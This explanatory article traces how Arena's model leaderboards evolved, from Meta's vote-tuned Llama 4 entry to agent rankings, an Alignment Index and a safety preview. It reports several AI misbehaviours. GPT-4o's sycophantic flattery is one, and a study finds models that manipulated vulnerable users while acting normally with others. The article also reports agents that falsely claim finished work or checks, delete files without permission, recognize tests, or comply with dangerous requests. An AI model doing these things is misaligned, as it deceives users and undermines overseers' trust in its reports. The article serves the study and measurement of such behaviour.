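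A model's score can rise after training because its work functions better, not just because of flattery or polish. In November 2026, Arena reported on training models to build software applications. An AI agent tried out each application as a user would, and the researchers used its verdict as the only reward. The trained model gained 50 Arena points, equivalent to an expected score of 57% against the earlier version. Human voters evidently also preferred applications that worked better.

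### The Llama 4 entry

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised a score of 1417 on Arena for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That score put the model in second place, but the version of Maverick that people could download was different.

After users complained that the public model didn't match its ranking, Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving Meta's entry. The Decoder (2025) reports that the entry's answers were consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals' and often used emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a custom model optimized for human preference. It also said that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers".

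Arena then added the public version. By 11 April it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AiNews reports that it was below several older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Picking the top scorer among Meta's 27 private variants would typically add only about 20 points through luck, too little to explain the 30-place gap between the two versions of Maverick. Most of the gap must reflect a real difference in how much voters liked them. Because both were versions of the same model, comparing them is close to a natural experiment on tuning a model for chat.

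It is unclear from Meta's statements whether it trained the entry on Arena prompts, Arena votes or the preferences of its own paid raters. Meta never released the entry, so outsiders could not check whether tuning it for conversation had made it worse at programming or mathematics.

Meta told reporters that it experiments with many custom versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid such entries, and the entry's name included the word "experimental". But the announcement did not explain that the score belonged to a model nobody could download. Arena promised to tighten its rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

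Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a start-up, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's summary of the interview. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

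LeCun was leaving Meta when he said this, and the published quotations don't list the benchmarks. But his account of Arena matches the public record, since Meta attributed the score to a special chat version in its announcement. Llama 4 is so far a well-documented case of a company tuning a model for human preference and advertising the resulting rank, but it isn't evidence that Arena votes made Meta's public models worse.

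### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the model's background instructions late on 27 April to reduce the effect, and started restoring the previous version the next day.

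The feedback that OpenAI blamed for GPT‑4o's sycophancy came from ChatGPT users, not from Arena. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

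OpenAI's diagnosis is better evidence than an outsider's guess because the company had access to the training records. But OpenAI called the diagnosis an early assessment, and the update had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings would require training the same update without them, and OpenAI has not published such a test.

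*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams and colleagues, isolates the effect of such feedback by training models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who responded well to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognize them and behave normally with everyone else. Real users are more varied than simulated ones, but the result suggests that a model's average behaviour can look fine while a small group gets much worse answers.

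OpenAI's tests failed to stop the update partly because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. Before launch, the company gives a new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they use the product. These users liked the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive user data, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

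Arena has the same limitation. If a model wins votes because training has made it more flattering, more votes will confirm its high rank without revealing the cause. Arena's battles are also short, so a voter may enjoy praise that would be tiresome after a week.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to give expert testers' impressions more weight. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, could block a launch even if users liked the model. It planned to adjust its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. The effect of these commitments depends on how well OpenAI can measure such qualities.

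The timing of the episode is only weak evidence that Arena contributed to it, because OpenAI has described another cause. The episode happened three weeks after the dispute over Llama 4, and versions of ChatGPT-4o had often ranked near the top of Arena. But OpenAI had a much larger source of feedback of its own, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and Arena had announced a total of only 3 million votes by then. A general trend towards longer or more cheerful chatbot answers would be equally hard to attribute to Arena, because paid raters and ordinary users may have the same tastes as Arena's voters.

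### Ranking agents by their work

Arena now relies less on preference votes, particularly for agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In June 2026, it introduced Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on what happens while people use agents for their own work. Agent Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research at 10.8%.

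Users don't compare two answers to produce these rankings. Under the method that Arena (2026) describes, the site randomly assigns a main model to each session and measures the outcome. The score of a model is then

average outcome with this model − average outcome with a model drawn at random

Random assignment gives all models a similar mix of users and tasks, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from the models. Recent sessions count more than old ones, as recent games do in Elo's system, because the set of models being compared keeps changing.

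The first version of the leaderboard averaged five measures:

- whether the user marked the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the user accepted the agent's response to a correction
- how many further commands the agent needed after making an error on the command line
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist

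The last two don't depend on anyone's opinion, but the others do. An approve button is much like ChatGPT's thumbs-up, and a charming agent may get more praise for the same work. They still have an advantage over votes on chat answers, because users often have to use the result. Someone who asks for a working website will probably notice if it doesn't load.

Arena added costs to the rankings in August. It calculates the cost of each session, since a model with low prices can still be expensive if it takes many steps or users often have to correct it. In Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, Claude Opus 5.5 had a net improvement of 20.35% over the average model, at a median cost of $6.17 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol had about two-thirds of that improvement, 13.72%, at about an eighth of the cost, $0.75.

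In November, Arena replaced these percentages with index scores and separate rankings for coding, office work and chat. The table shows some results from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, which covers 69 models and more than a million sessions. The words in brackets show each model's effort level.

| Model | Coding Index | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
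| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1487 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1380 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1291 | $2.17 | 17 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (Max) | 1275 | $1.65 | 23 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Medium) | 1232 | $0.80 | 7 minutes |

Fable 5.2 leads by 107 points but costs nearly four times as much as Opus 5.5 and 15 times as much as Gemini 4 Carbon. On task completion alone, it ranks second, eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 and four ahead of Opus 5.5. Most of its overall lead seems to come from the other measures, which are praise, response to corrections and reliability on the command line. A buyer who cares only about finished tasks may have little reason to pay for it.

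### The Alignment Index

Users can approve a task based only on what they know about it. Arena found that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which it called "bluffing". An agent that falsely claims to have tested its code may get the same approval as one that did test it. This is the same problem as the convincing wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but the consequences can be worse because agents also delete files and send messages.

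On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index to measure such behaviour in real sessions. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it covers three kinds of failure:

- unauthorised actions, such as deleting files without permission
- false attribution, in which the agent credits a statement or fact to the wrong source
- deceptive completion, in which the agent falsely claims to have finished a task

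The first results compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the top scorers, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even the best models made serious errors, including claiming to have run checks that they had not. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models were at the top of the preliminary list, with Opus 5.5 sixth. On the Coding Index in November, Opus 5.5 was second and the best-placed version of GPT-6.1 Sol was 13th, so a model's rank on one list is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

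In its October funding announcement, Arena argued that fixed tests fail once a model recognizes that it is being tested. Sessions with real users reduce this problem because they have no standard questions for a model to recognize. But they also have no answer key, so Arena must decide from each session's record whether an action was unauthorised or a claim was false.

On 3 December 2026, Arena released a preview of an agent safety ranking that uses no human votes. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena selected 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Arena gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models in an environment without internet access, and had other AI models judge whether they had helped.

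The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate, 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, 44.2%. When Arena measured how often a model complied at least once in five attempts at a request, the average rose to 28.8% and M3.1 Flash's rate to 68.3%. If M3.1 Flash had an independent 44.2% chance of complying on every run, that rate would have been about 95%. It therefore seems to comply with some kinds of request almost every time and consistently refuse others.

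Models that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began with a written response. An agent that is going to comply has more reason to start with a tool, so this doesn't prove that making an agent write first would make it safer. The final answer alone can also be misleading, because in 29.5% of cases the model eventually refused but had already taken some action. The preview does not include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test next with the same method.
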